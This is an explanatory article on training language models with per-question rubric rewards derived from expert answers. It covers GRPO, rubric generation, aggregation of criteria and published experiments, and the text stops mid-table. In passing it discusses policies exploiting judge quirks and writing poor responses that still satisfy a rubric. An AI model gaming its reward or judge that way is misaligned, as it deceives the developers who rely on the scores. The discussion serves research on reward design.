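# Per-question rubrics derived from expert answers as rewards for training language models

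## What is a per-question rubric reward, and what problem does it address?

A per-question rubric reward is a way to grade a language model's answers during training when no program can check whether they are good. Usually, another language model turns an expert's answer to a question into a short checklist for that question alone. A separate model then grades new answers against the checklist, and the model being trained learns to produce answers that score well. The approach became prominent in 2025, mainly in medicine and science, where specialists can write good answers but software cannot check new ones.

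The policy is the model being trained. A response is an answer it writes, and the reward is the number that response receives. The rubric is a checklist of criteria, each of which a response either meets or does not meet. The judge is the model that marks responses against the rubric. The reference answer is the expert's answer, although in some datasets the "expert" is a strong language model.

### How a number changes a model

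Language models first learn by imitation, predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes several responses to the same question, and each response receives a reward. The training procedure then adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses with higher rewards become more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. The policy never sees a correct answer to copy, so it learns about quality only from the rewards, including any mistakes in them.

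Most of the work on rubric rewards uses a procedure called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. GRPO turns each reward into an "advantage", a measure of how a response compares with the others in its group. In the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out, for a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G:

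$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four responses to one question earn 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15. Their mean is 0.5, so they differ from it by 0.35, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.35. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation, 0.25, gives advantages of 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the first two responses and lowers it in the last two, in proportion to the size of each advantage. To keep the change modest, the procedure caps the benefit from changing a token's probability in one step and penalises the policy for drifting away from a fixed earlier model.

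Some properties of this formula matter a good deal once the rewards come from a fallible judge. Add 0.1 to all four rewards and the advantages stay exactly as they were, so a judge that is uniformly too generous does no harm. A judge that gives all four responses the same mark, on the other hand, teaches nothing, because every response then sits at the mean and every advantage is zero. (The denominator is also zero in that case, and implementations add a small constant to avoid the division, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.)

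The division also exaggerates small gaps between rewards. If the four rewards were 0.535, 0.505, 0.495 and 0.465, with gaps a tenth as large, the advantages would still be 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes this as a bias towards questions on which the rewards hardly vary. When a model is the judge, gaps that small may be noise, but they affect the advantages as much as real differences in quality would. The GRPO variant in DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) omits the division and only subtracts the group mean.

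### Where the automatic check runs out

In mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to compute. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which a verifiable reward is 1 if the response matches the known correct answer and 0 if it does not. The check may compare a final number or run a program against test cases, and neither requires anyone to judge the response.

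One question in the medical training set released with the same paper concerns a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood), with a base deficit of −40 mEq/L. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The reference answer multiplies 40 by 65 by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, but advises giving only about 150 mEq in the first four hours because rapid correction could harm him.

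A program that searched each response for "150" would pass one that guessed the number or followed it with reckless advice. It would fail a response that proposed two or three doses of 50 mEq with a blood test after each, which a clinician might well accept. Questions without a numerical answer are even harder to check this way.

Many legal questions don't have an answer that a program can check by matching text. One example is whether a landlord can evict a tenant who stopped paying rent because the heating has been broken since autumn. A competent answer depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, whether the tenant gave notice and how much rent is outstanding, and no two lawyers would word it the same way. If the program checks for a match with the whole reference answer, every response scores 0, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing. If the developer reduces the reference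 answer to "yes" or "no", a random guess is right half the time, and the reasoning, which is what the client needs, doesn't affect the reward.

### Four ways to score one response

Without an automatic check, the reward has to come from some kind of judgement. There are four common ways to produce the reward, and the bicarbonate question can illustrate all four.

The simplest method is direct scoring. The judge receives only the question and the response, and rates the response from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). The trainer rescales the rating to lie between 0 and 1. To mark down a response that orders all 780 mEq at once, the judge must recognize without help that the full dose is unsafe.

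Reference scoring gives the judge the reference answer as well. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge is instructed to rate from 1 to 10 how well the response compares with the reference, considering accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness. The judge can check the dose against the reference value of about 150 mEq, but it must still determine anew for each response how much an omission matters, such as leaving out the formula or the warning about rapid correction.

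A preference reward model works from a different kind of evidence. People (or a model standing in for them) look at pairs of answers and choose the better one of each pair, and a separate model learns to predict the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

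$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each response a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The reward model then scores new responses on its own, and its score becomes the reward. As in GRPO, only differences between scores matter, since adding a constant to both doesn't change the probability. For the bicarbonate question, such a model would take the question and the response as input, without a reference answer, and return a single number with no explanation. Gunjal and colleagues object that preference reward models tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons.

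The fourth way is the rubric. For the bicarbonate question, the dataset contains seven criteria, here in shortened form.

| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids the complications of overcorrection | Important | 4 |
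| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq before adjusting the dose | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 accurately | Important | 3 |
| Notes that the base deficit means severe acidosis and calls for caution | Optional | 2 |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 |

The last line is a pitfall criterion: it names an omission, and a response that commits it loses reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward in general as a weighted sum, in which each criterion's mark counts in proportion to its weight. Gunjal and colleagues also divide by the total weight, so that questions with long and short rubrics stay comparable:

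$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. A verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion, "matches the known answer".

Adding up the weights can rank a dangerous answer above a correct one. The six positive criteria carry 22 points. A response that says only "give about 150 mEq over four hours" meets one of them and earns 5 out of 22, or 0.23. A response that applies the formula and cites the patient's data correctly, but then orders the full 780 mEq at once, meets the formula and data criteria and earns 8 out of 22, or 0.36. Both then lose the same point for the pitfall, so the overdose scores higher than the right dose because it came with more working. The instructions that Gunjal and colleagues gave to the rubric-writing model describe an essential criterion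 as one whose absence makes a response invalid, but a sum does not enforce that. The problem arises under explicit aggregation, where the judge marks each criterion and a fixed formula adds up the weights. Under implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score, so it could in principle put the overdose last.

Rubric scoring and reference scoring both start from the same reference answer. The rubric's writer decides in advance which parts of that answer matter and how much, so the judge doesn't have to decide this anew for each response. A doctor can also read the list and object to it. The rubric adds no medical knowledge to the reference answer except what its writer knew. If rubrics train better policies than reference scoring does, the gain has to come from breaking the answer into parts or from the writer's additions.

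Rubric rewards also overlap with preference reward models more than the fourfold division suggests. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it when a rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. The model therefore learns from human preferences to write checklists.

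### From exam to training signal

Researchers used rubrics to test language models before they used them to train any. The most important of these tests for this subject is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for judging a model's replies, an average of between nine and ten per conversation, and a language model grades the replies against them. Because each conversation has its own criteria, they can cover things that a general instruction such as "be accurate" would never mention.

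In July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, published *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used rubrics to train models rather than just test them. Viswanathan and colleagues published work on checklists as a training signal the same month, with an emphasis on following instructions. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to search for sources and write long reports, credits both papers for the idea. *Rubrics as Rewards* later appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and is the closest thing the field has to a standard experiment on expert questions.

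The study uses a medical set of 20,166 questions, half of them about diagnosis, and a science set of 20,625, mostly in chemistry and physics. Both draw on existing public collections of questions with answers. Gunjal and colleagues describe the reference answers as the work of "experts or stronger LLMs", so language models may have written some of them. Two OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from those answers, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

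The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters. For each question it wrote 16 responses. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, acted as judge, GRPO updated the policy, and the run lasted 300 steps on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Gunjal and colleagues repeated this with different rewards while holding the starting policy constant:

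- direct scoring;
- reference scoring;
- a generic rubric of four equally weighted criteria, the same for every question (correct, complete, concise, helpful);
- per-question rubrics with explicit aggregation;
- per-question rubrics with implicit aggregation.

They also tested the untrained policy and Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of it. They did not include a preference reward model, so the main experiment cannot show whether rubrics beat one. The paper's criticism of such models is based on earlier literature.

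The medical policies were tested on HealthBench. The science policies were tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, ten times with the answer options shuffled. Policies trained using per-question rubrics with implicit aggregation scored higher on both benchmarks, by up to a relative 31% over direct scoring on HealthBench and by a much smaller margin over reference scoring.

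Two supplementary experiments use HealthBench differently. In one, the researchers trained on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare the physicians' criteria with model-written rubrics. In the other, they tested judges without training a model. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote clinician-approved answers to make them worse, and the researchers screened the results by hand. Judges of various sizes scored 3,027 pairs of original and degraded answers, succeeding on a pair if they gave the original the higher score.

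Testing on HealthBench makes rubric rewards look somewhat better than they are, because HealthBench also grades with rubrics and the policy has already learned to satisfy checklists. GPT-4o-mini also both assigned the training rewards and graded the HealthBench responses, so any quirk of that judge that the policy learned to exploit would raise both scores. GPQA-Diamond avoids these problems because its multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong, and the gain over direct scoring there was at most 7%, again in relative terms.

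Another limitation is that the models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini, were small even when they came out in 2024 and are several generations behind the leading systems as of late 2026. It is hard to guess in which direction this skews the results. Rubrics helped the weakest judges most in the experiment with degraded answers, which suggests that a strong modern judge might gain less from them. A stronger policy might also be better at finding poor responses that satisfy the rubric.

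### What developers say they use

Evidence from larger models is thinner and comes from the developers' own technical reports. The clearest is *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which describes training the model with GRPO in a single stage that mixed several kinds of task. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and for agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over multiple steps. For general tasks it used a judge model, and "each prompt has its own rubrics for evaluation". This confirms that a developer has used per-question rubrics to train a large model, but it doesn't show who wrote the rubrics, whether each was based on a reference answer, or how much they contributed to the result.

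According to DeepSeek's next report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. That kind of model learns from human annotation to output a single score. DeepSeek instead used what the report calls "rubric-guided RL data" and a judge that reasons in text. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles at once. DeepSeek claims that this makes scoring highly robust and needs only a small set of human annotations, but it gives no measurements to support the claim. The report also doesn't say that each prompt has its own rubric, so it is evidence for rubrics in general but not necessarily for per-question ones. Another concern is that a policy judging its own work may miss the same errors it failed to recognise when writing.

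StepFun, another Chinese developer, describes a more conventional arrangement in its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), where the policy researches a query and writes a report on it. Marking each report with a large model would have taken dozens of calls, which StepFun considered too slow and expensive for training at scale. It instead trained a dedicated judge, which supplied most of the reward, to imitate a stronger model's marks and explanations. Each of the judge's training examples combines a query, its rubrics and a report. The judge gives each criterion one of three verdicts, but the reward formula reduces these to two, on the principle of "no reward unless fully satisfied", to keep the policy from being rewarded for half-finished work. The judge in *DR Tulu*, by contrast, can award half a mark.

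## How is an expert's answer turned into a checklist?

In the simplest method, a language model reads a question and its reference answer and writes the whole rubric in a single pass. Gunjal and colleagues published their two prompts for doing this, one for medicine and one for science. Readers can use the prompts and the resulting rubrics to see how much of a checklist comes from the expert and how much from the model.

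### What the generator receives and returns

The generator (the model that writes the rubric) receives the question and the reference answer. It sees no responses from the policy, so it has to guess which mistakes the policy will make. The prompt asks for 7 to 20 criteria, depending on how complex the question is. Each criterion consists of a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight, and the description must begin with the name of one of four classes. The medical prompt defines them like this:

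| Class | What belongs in it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts and safety checks; a response that lacks one is invalid | 5 |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness or clarity | 3 to 4 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 |
| Pitfall | Mistakes or omissions that are common on this particular question | −1 or −2 |

Each criterion must also be self-contained, meaning that someone without expertise could mark it without looking anything up. One of the prompt's examples is "Identifies non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive modality for ureteric stones". A judge can check a response against that criterion without medical knowledge. Marking a criterion like "names the best scan" would require knowing which scan is best, and a weak judge might accept the wrong one.

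Self-containment is one of four aims that Gunjal and colleagues set for a good rubric. They also want it to draw on expert knowledge, ideally from human experts or a good substitute, and to cover many sides of quality, including accuracy, coherence, completeness, style and safety, as well as common errors. Finally, they want the weights to reflect each criterion's importance, so that a factual mistake lowers the score more than clumsy wording does.

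When the reference answer is short, expert grounding conflicts with broad coverage, because the generator can reach full coverage only by adding material of its own. The prompt's closing instruction gives priority to coverage, describing the reference answer as "not necessarily exhaustive" and adding "use it only as guidance".

The released rubrics average 7.5 criteria, barely above the minimum of seven. Most questions therefore probably got seven or eight criteria regardless of difficulty, and the instruction to match length to complexity probably had little effect. Going by the published counts, a typical medical rubric has two or three essential criteria, two or three important ones, one or two optional ones and one pitfall.

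### A one-sentence answer and seven criteria

Gunjal and colleagues give one full example from their science set. The question asks how soluble boric acid is in ethanol compared with benzene, "considering the principles of 'likes dissolve likes' and the role of Ksp values". (Ksp, the solubility product constant, describes how far a salt dissolves into ions.) The question also asks for the reasoning and for examples of how "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers, which help liquids such as oil and water mix) could affect solubility.

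The full reference answer is "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." The generator produced seven criteria from this sentence. They are shortened here, and an added column shows where each one comes from.

| Criterion | Class | Weight | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene | Essential | 5 | Reference answer |
| Explains "like dissolves like" by contrasting polar ethanol with non-polar benzene | Essential | 5 | Principle from the question, contrast from the generator |
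| Discusses the usual role of Ksp values, although boric acid is covalent rather than ionic | Important | 4 | Topic from the question, chemistry from the generator |
| Explains how "immulcifiers" could change solubility, with an example | Important | 4 | Question |
| Uses the chemical properties of boric acid and the solvents to justify the difference | Important | 4 | Generator, prompted by the request for reasoning |
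| Adds further examples or a short account of how solvation works | Optional | 2 | Generator |
| Must not assume that Ksp values for ionic compounds determine the solubility of boric acid | Pitfall | −1 | Generator |

The expert supplied one criterion, worth 5 of the 24 positive points. The generator wrote the criteria for the other 19, drawing partly on the question for some of them.

Much of what it added is reasonable. The question asks for an explanation and the reference answer gives none, so a rubric limited to the reference would ignore most of what the person wanted to know. The warning about Ksp is also sound chemistry. But no expert is on record as giving that warning, or as judging the polarity explanation essential and the Ksp discussion only important.

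Other additions are worse. The rubric repeats the word "immulcifiers" and awards 4 points for explaining how these things work. The criterion on chemical properties doesn't say which properties, so the judge has to know them, which defeats the aim of self-containment. The pitfall is worded backwards. Instead of naming the error, it describes the correct behaviour and still has a negative weight, so on a literal reading a response loses a point for getting the chemistry right. (One of the formulas that Gunjal and colleagues used in training counts an avoided pitfall in the response's favour, which would undo the damage here.)

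The reference answer scores 5 of 24, or about 0.21, on its own rubric because it meets the first criterion and no other positive one. A policy that reproduced the expert's answer exactly would therefore get a low reward, and it could raise that reward only by including things the expert left out.

One expert answer is compatible with many checklists. A different generator could have written a rubric that required a mention of hydrogen bonding between ethanol and the hydroxyl groups of boric acid, or of approximate solubilities in grams per litre, and left out emulsifiers. That rubric would agree with the reference answer just as well, but it would rank some responses differently, and a policy trained on it would learn to write about different things. The reference answer doesn't cover any of the points on which the rubrics differ, so the choice between them depends on the generator's knowledge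 and preferences.

The size of the gap depends on the reference answer. The one for the bicarbonate question was much fuller, and nearly everything in that rubric comes from it, except the patient's PCO2 and HCO3 values, which the generator took from the question. The generator still had to choose the weights, and the ones it chose let an answer with an overdose score higher than one with the right dose. Longer expert documents leave less to invent, which is part of the appeal of drawing rubrics from court judgments or research papers. Gunjal and colleagues give the average length of their questions, 45 words in medicine and 53 in science, but not of their reference answers, so it isn't clear how many of their rubrics resemble the one for boric acid.

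### Does a stronger generator write better rubrics?

If the generator's knowledge fills the gap, a more knowledgeable generator should produce better rubrics and therefore better policies. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by withholding the reference answers. They had six models write rubrics from the questions alone, trained a separate policy on each set of rubrics, and tested each policy on the 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations. For comparison, they trained another policy on rubrics that o3-mini wrote with access to the reference answers.

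| Generator | Saw reference answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | No | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | No | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | No | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | No | 31.1% |

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that larger or more capable models generally write more effective rubrics. The table supports this only weakly. GPT-4o ranks first among the models that worked without references, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scores higher than the 32-billion one and within a point of the 72-billion one. The best and worst generators differ by 3.1 points.

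It is hard to say how much of that is noise, because each score comes from a single trained model. Gunjal and colleagues report repeated runs and confidence intervals only for the multiple-choice test, and those runs repeat the test on one trained model rather than repeating the training. If the scores of individual conversations had a standard deviation of 30 points (a guess, since the paper doesn't report it), the average over 1,000 conversations would have a standard error of about one point, not counting variation between training runs.

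In a separate experiment in the paper on the same 1,000 conversations, a policy trained on complete o3-mini rubrics, again written with reference answers, scored 37.2% rather than 35.9%. The two set-ups look nearly identical, so differences of about 1.3 points in the table should not be treated as meaningful, and the middle four generators can't be ranked. GPT-4o's lead over the weakest generator and the 3.5 points that o3-mini gained from seeing the reference answers may be real, but one run each is too few to be sure.

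### Newer generators, merged and made harder

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the generator matters more than this experiment could detect. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of about 110,000 questions with model-written rubrics, covering medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. The work comes mostly from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The rubrics for medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria each, about four times as many as those of Gunjal and colleagues.

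In the first of three steps for producing the rubrics, a generator receives the question, a reference response and a list of principles, such as that each criterion should test one thing and that several graders should agree on it. The reference response gives the criteria a concrete basis, but the paper doesn't say an expert wrote it. In the second step, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write candidate rubrics for the same question, and a model merges them, removing duplicates and resolving contradictions. The rationale is that different models miss different things.

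The third step makes the rubric harder, because GRPO learns almost nothing from a rubric on which every good response earns nearly full marks. A model examines two of the highest-scoring responses, looks for what makes them exceptional rather than just very good, and adds criteria for those qualities. In the paper's example, "Is the code correct?" becomes a question about whether the code handles an edge case within a stated running time. Even Qwen3-235B, a strong model, averages only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics.

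In the most informative experiment, Li, Zhao and colleagues kept the questions of Gunjal and colleagues and replaced only the rubrics. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base separately on the original medical rubrics and on rubrics from their own pipeline. The HealthBench score was 47.7 with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. The same change in science raised the score on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, from 76.7 to 82.5. The 14-point difference on HealthBench is far larger than the noise estimated above, so the text of the rubric can matter a great deal.

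Which part of the pipeline deserves the credit is less clear. The new rubrics come from models more than a year newer than GPT-4o, they are longer, and they contain no pitfall criteria. To separate the steps, Li, Zhao and colleagues added them one at a time, this time using their own medical questions:

| Rubric generation | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, plain prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
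| + principles and reference response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| + merging several models' rubrics | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| + harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Before training, the policy scored 22.8 on HealthBench. Generating the checklist with a plain request to a single strong model accounts for 38 of the 43 points gained. The three refinements add between one and three points each, with one figure per setting. The largest gain from a refinement comes from the last one on LLMEval-Med, a medical test whose items physicians had checked. A good modern generator probably accounts for most of the improvement, and the refinements help a little.

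In *RubricHub*'s main result, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, which grades health answers against checklists. The paper lists 67.2 for GPT-5. The model first learned to imitate high-scoring responses written by GPT-5.1, and then went through reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, it scored 66.2. The same two-stage training left the model far behind GPT-5 in general scientific ability, with 58.5 against 85.7 on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

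Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, also merge criteria from several models. Their work at Huawei concerns questions about images and restricts what the generator may write. For each task, the generator gets a short list of automatic checks, such as comparing times or comparing positions in a picture. Where possible, it has to write a criterion so that a model extracts a value from the response and a program checks that value. A model judges the remaining criteria. The generator may not present a complicated judgement as a yes-or-no value, for example by asking whether the response correctly says that a man wears a red hat and stands to the left of a bicycle.

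Models trained with this method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models trained on the same data with ordinary verifiable rewards. Yu and colleagues compared the whole system, so these results don't show how much the merging contributed.

Labeling a criterion essential also matters more in their system, because a response that fails any essential criterion receives no reward. The boric acid reference answer would therefore score zero, since it never explains polarity. A simple way to check any rubric is to grade the reference answer against the essential criteria and review those it fails. This would catch cases where the generator misread the expert or marked a detail of its own as essential. But a reference answer can also fail a good criterion because the answer is incomplete. In the boric acid rubric, automatically demoting every failed criterion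 would demote the one on polarity, which most chemists would want to keep.

### Splitting criteria that most responses meet

A generator that writes a rubric without example responses tends to produce criteria that almost every response meets. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Shen, Qiu and colleagues, addresses this by giving the generator eight responses to each question, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The generator proposes a first rubric, and if more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, it splits that criterion into narrower ones. For example, "explains the reasoning" might become "names the polarity of each solvent" and "links polarity to solubility". The procedure then repeats on the new criteria.

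Two filters remove bad proposals. One discards a criterion that favours the output of a weak model, Llama3-8B, over that of GPT-4o. The other discards a criterion that largely repeats an existing one. The loop stops once the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals for a question. By then, the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The paper justifies this with a bound on how often a rubric picks the wrong one of two responses. Each criterion has an edge μ, which measures how strongly its verdict leans towards the better response on average, and the rest of its verdict is noise with variance σ². If all m criteria have equal weights, edges and variances, and any two of them have noise with correlation ρ, the bound simplifies to

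$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The last fraction determines how much extra criteria lower the bound on the error rate. When the criteria's errors are independent (ρ = 0), going from 7 criteria to 20 raises the fraction from 7 to 20, and the bound falls steeply. When ρ is 0.5, the fraction rises only from 1.75 to 1.90, so the 13 new criteria add almost nothing. Pieces of the same broad criterion are likely to be correlated, so the method needs to filter out repetition and weight the criteria to correct for overlap. The argument also assumes that μ is positive, meaning that each criterion favours the better response more often than not.

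Shen and colleagues first tested the rubrics without training a policy. A judge compared two answers, and the researchers counted how often it picked the right one. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding; Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has about 10,200 pairs on which people had stated a preference. With GPT-4o as both generator and judge, the accuracies were:

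| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| From the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| From the question and sampled responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split and filtered, weights corrected for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

A rubric written from the question alone made the judge less accurate than it was with no rubric, and its accuracy on JudgeBench fell below chance. Letting the rubric writer see sampled responses recovered most of the loss. Splitting and filtering then added 3.2 points on JudgeBench, which is within the sampling error for 350 pairs, and 6.5 points on PPE, a much larger benchmark where the gain exceeds sampling error.

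The sampled responses may have helped the generator mainly as reference answers, rather than by aiding discrimination, because the four good ones came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. That can't be the whole explanation, because a 405-billion-parameter Llama model given the same samples reached only 56.0% on JudgeBench, slightly below its 57.4% without a rubric.

The weak point for expert questions is that the filter relies on GPT-4o being right. If GPT-4o omits a drug interaction that the small Llama model mentions, a criterion that requires the interaction would favour Llama, and the filter would discard that criterion. The method therefore tends to lose the criteria on which the stronger model is wrong, which are the ones where an expert would be most useful. Replacing GPT-4o's answer with the expert's would be a natural fix, provided the expert's answer is better on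 every point that a criterion might test.

### Choosing criteria under which the expert wins

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, built a method on that assumption in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They wanted a reward that would discourage "AI slop", the bland, padded prose that language models often produce. They removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from a good academic paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. A judge then compared the replacement with the original.

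When asked only which version was better, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 chose the model's section over the human's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Rubrics favored the model even more strongly. When GPT-5.6 devised a standard way of writing a rubric for each missing section, the model's version outscored the human's every time. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news article about the blog post in which Meta first presented this work, the initial rubrics tended to penalize human authors for deliberate omissions and to reward breadth and fluency. The boric acid rubric, which gives its own reference answer 5 points out of 24, shows the same bias on a small scale.

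To fix this, Li, Jin and colleagues search for rubrics that score the expert's answer above the model's. They edit the instructions a model uses to write all the rubrics, rather than the individual rubrics. In each round, a second model is given the current instructions, the average gap between human and model scores, and the cases where the human answer scored lower. It then proposes new instructions that should widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit stops the instructions from accumulating demands, and the search keeps the best version from all the rounds. The policy then trains on the resulting rubrics, and the search repeats with the improved policy's answers, so the rubrics change as training proceeds.

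A pilot study used 52 sections, taken from eight papers for the search and five for checking the result. On the five, the human score started 4.2 points below the model score, moved above it in the fourth of seven rounds, and was 2.76 points higher at best. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human average rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

Here the expert's text is used to test the finished rubric, whereas Gunjal and colleagues use it as source material for criteria and don't check the rubric against it. (The model described earlier that learns to write rubrics from people's choices between research reports is similar, but uses readers' preferences in place of expert authorship.) But a rubric can pass this test without measuring quality. Model prose has recognisable habits, and a criterion that penalised them would also put the human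 text first on new papers. Success on the five held-out papers therefore shows that the rubrics can distinguish human from model writing, but not that they can identify good writing. The instruction to avoid superficial tells addresses this problem only if the model follows it.

Human readers could settle the matter, but Novaknown counts only 38 human judgments so far. In 18 of them, Meta's researchers blindly compared versions of sections from their own papers and preferred the trained policy, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, to the untrained one by 16 to 2. In the other 20, readers of short stories preferred the trained policy by 19 to 1. Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 16 to 2 less than once in a thousand tries, so the sample is large enough to show that these readers thought the writing had improved. The larger problems are that the method's inventors made nearly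 half of the judgments, and that the comparison was with an untrained model, which a policy trained on ordinary rubrics might also have beaten.

The gains on the learned rubrics were also uneven. On a scale where human writing scores 10, training raised the model's score from 2.8 to 8.2 on stories but only from 2.7 to 4.0 on Wikipedia articles, where GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training. Meta attributes the weak Wikipedia result in part to the model that judged responses during training.

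The method would help with expert questions in medicine or science only if the reference answers are better than what the policy writes. A published introduction may well be better, but nearly any current model would give a fuller and more useful reply than the one-sentence expert answer on boric acid. If criteria were chosen to make that sentence score higher than the model's reply, the most reliable criterion would be brevity.

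## How do the marks on a checklist become one reward?

A judge may mark a response on seven criteria, but GRPO needs one number per response. Explicit aggregation computes that number from the verdicts with a fixed formula, while implicit aggregation has the judge assign it. The choice of method can change which of two responses the policy learns to favour, even when the verdicts stay the same.

### Adding up the weights

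The explicit formula divides the total weight of the criteria a response meets by the total weight of the rubric. The released rubrics include numeric weights from the generator, such as the 5s and 4s for the bicarbonate question, but in their explicit training runs Gunjal and colleagues instead used one hand-set weight for each class: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

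The pitfall weight is positive because, according to a footnote in the paper, pitfalls are worded as things a response gets right, such as "The response avoids misinformation". A response that avoids the error earns the 0.9. The released examples instead describe the error and give it a negative weight.

Negative weights can push the reward outside the range 0 to 1. The bicarbonate rubric has 22 positive points and one negative, so the denominator is 21. A perfect response scores 22/21, or about 1.05, and a response that meets none of the positive criteria and commits the pitfall scores about −0.05. Some later work divides by the positive weights alone, which caps the reward at 1.

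The sign convention alone makes no difference under GRPO. For a pitfall of size v, one convention subtracts v from responses that commit it and the other adds v to responses that avoid it, so the two numerators differ by v for every response to the question. That constant drops out of GRPO's advantages, and so does the change of denominator. The size of v and the wording of the pitfall still matter. If a developer applied the weight of +0.9 to the bicarbonate pitfall without rephrasing it, responses would earn credit for leaving out the risks of overcorrection.

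### The right dose against the full calculation

Two invented responses to the bicarbonate question show how much can depend on the weights. The shorter one reads: "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours. Correct only part of the deficit at first, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous." The other gives the formula, calculates 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, and correctly cites the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3. It then recommends giving all 780 mEq in the first four hours, with no warning.

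| Criterion | Class weight | Numeric weight | Terse response | Full-dose response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the correction is partial | 0.7 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before adjusting the dose | 0.7 | 3 | No | Yes, on a lenient reading |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | 3 | No | Yes |
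| Notes that the base deficit means severe acidosis | 0.3 | 2 | No | No |
| Pitfall: omits the risks of overcorrection | 0.9 if avoided | −1 if committed | Avoided | Committed |

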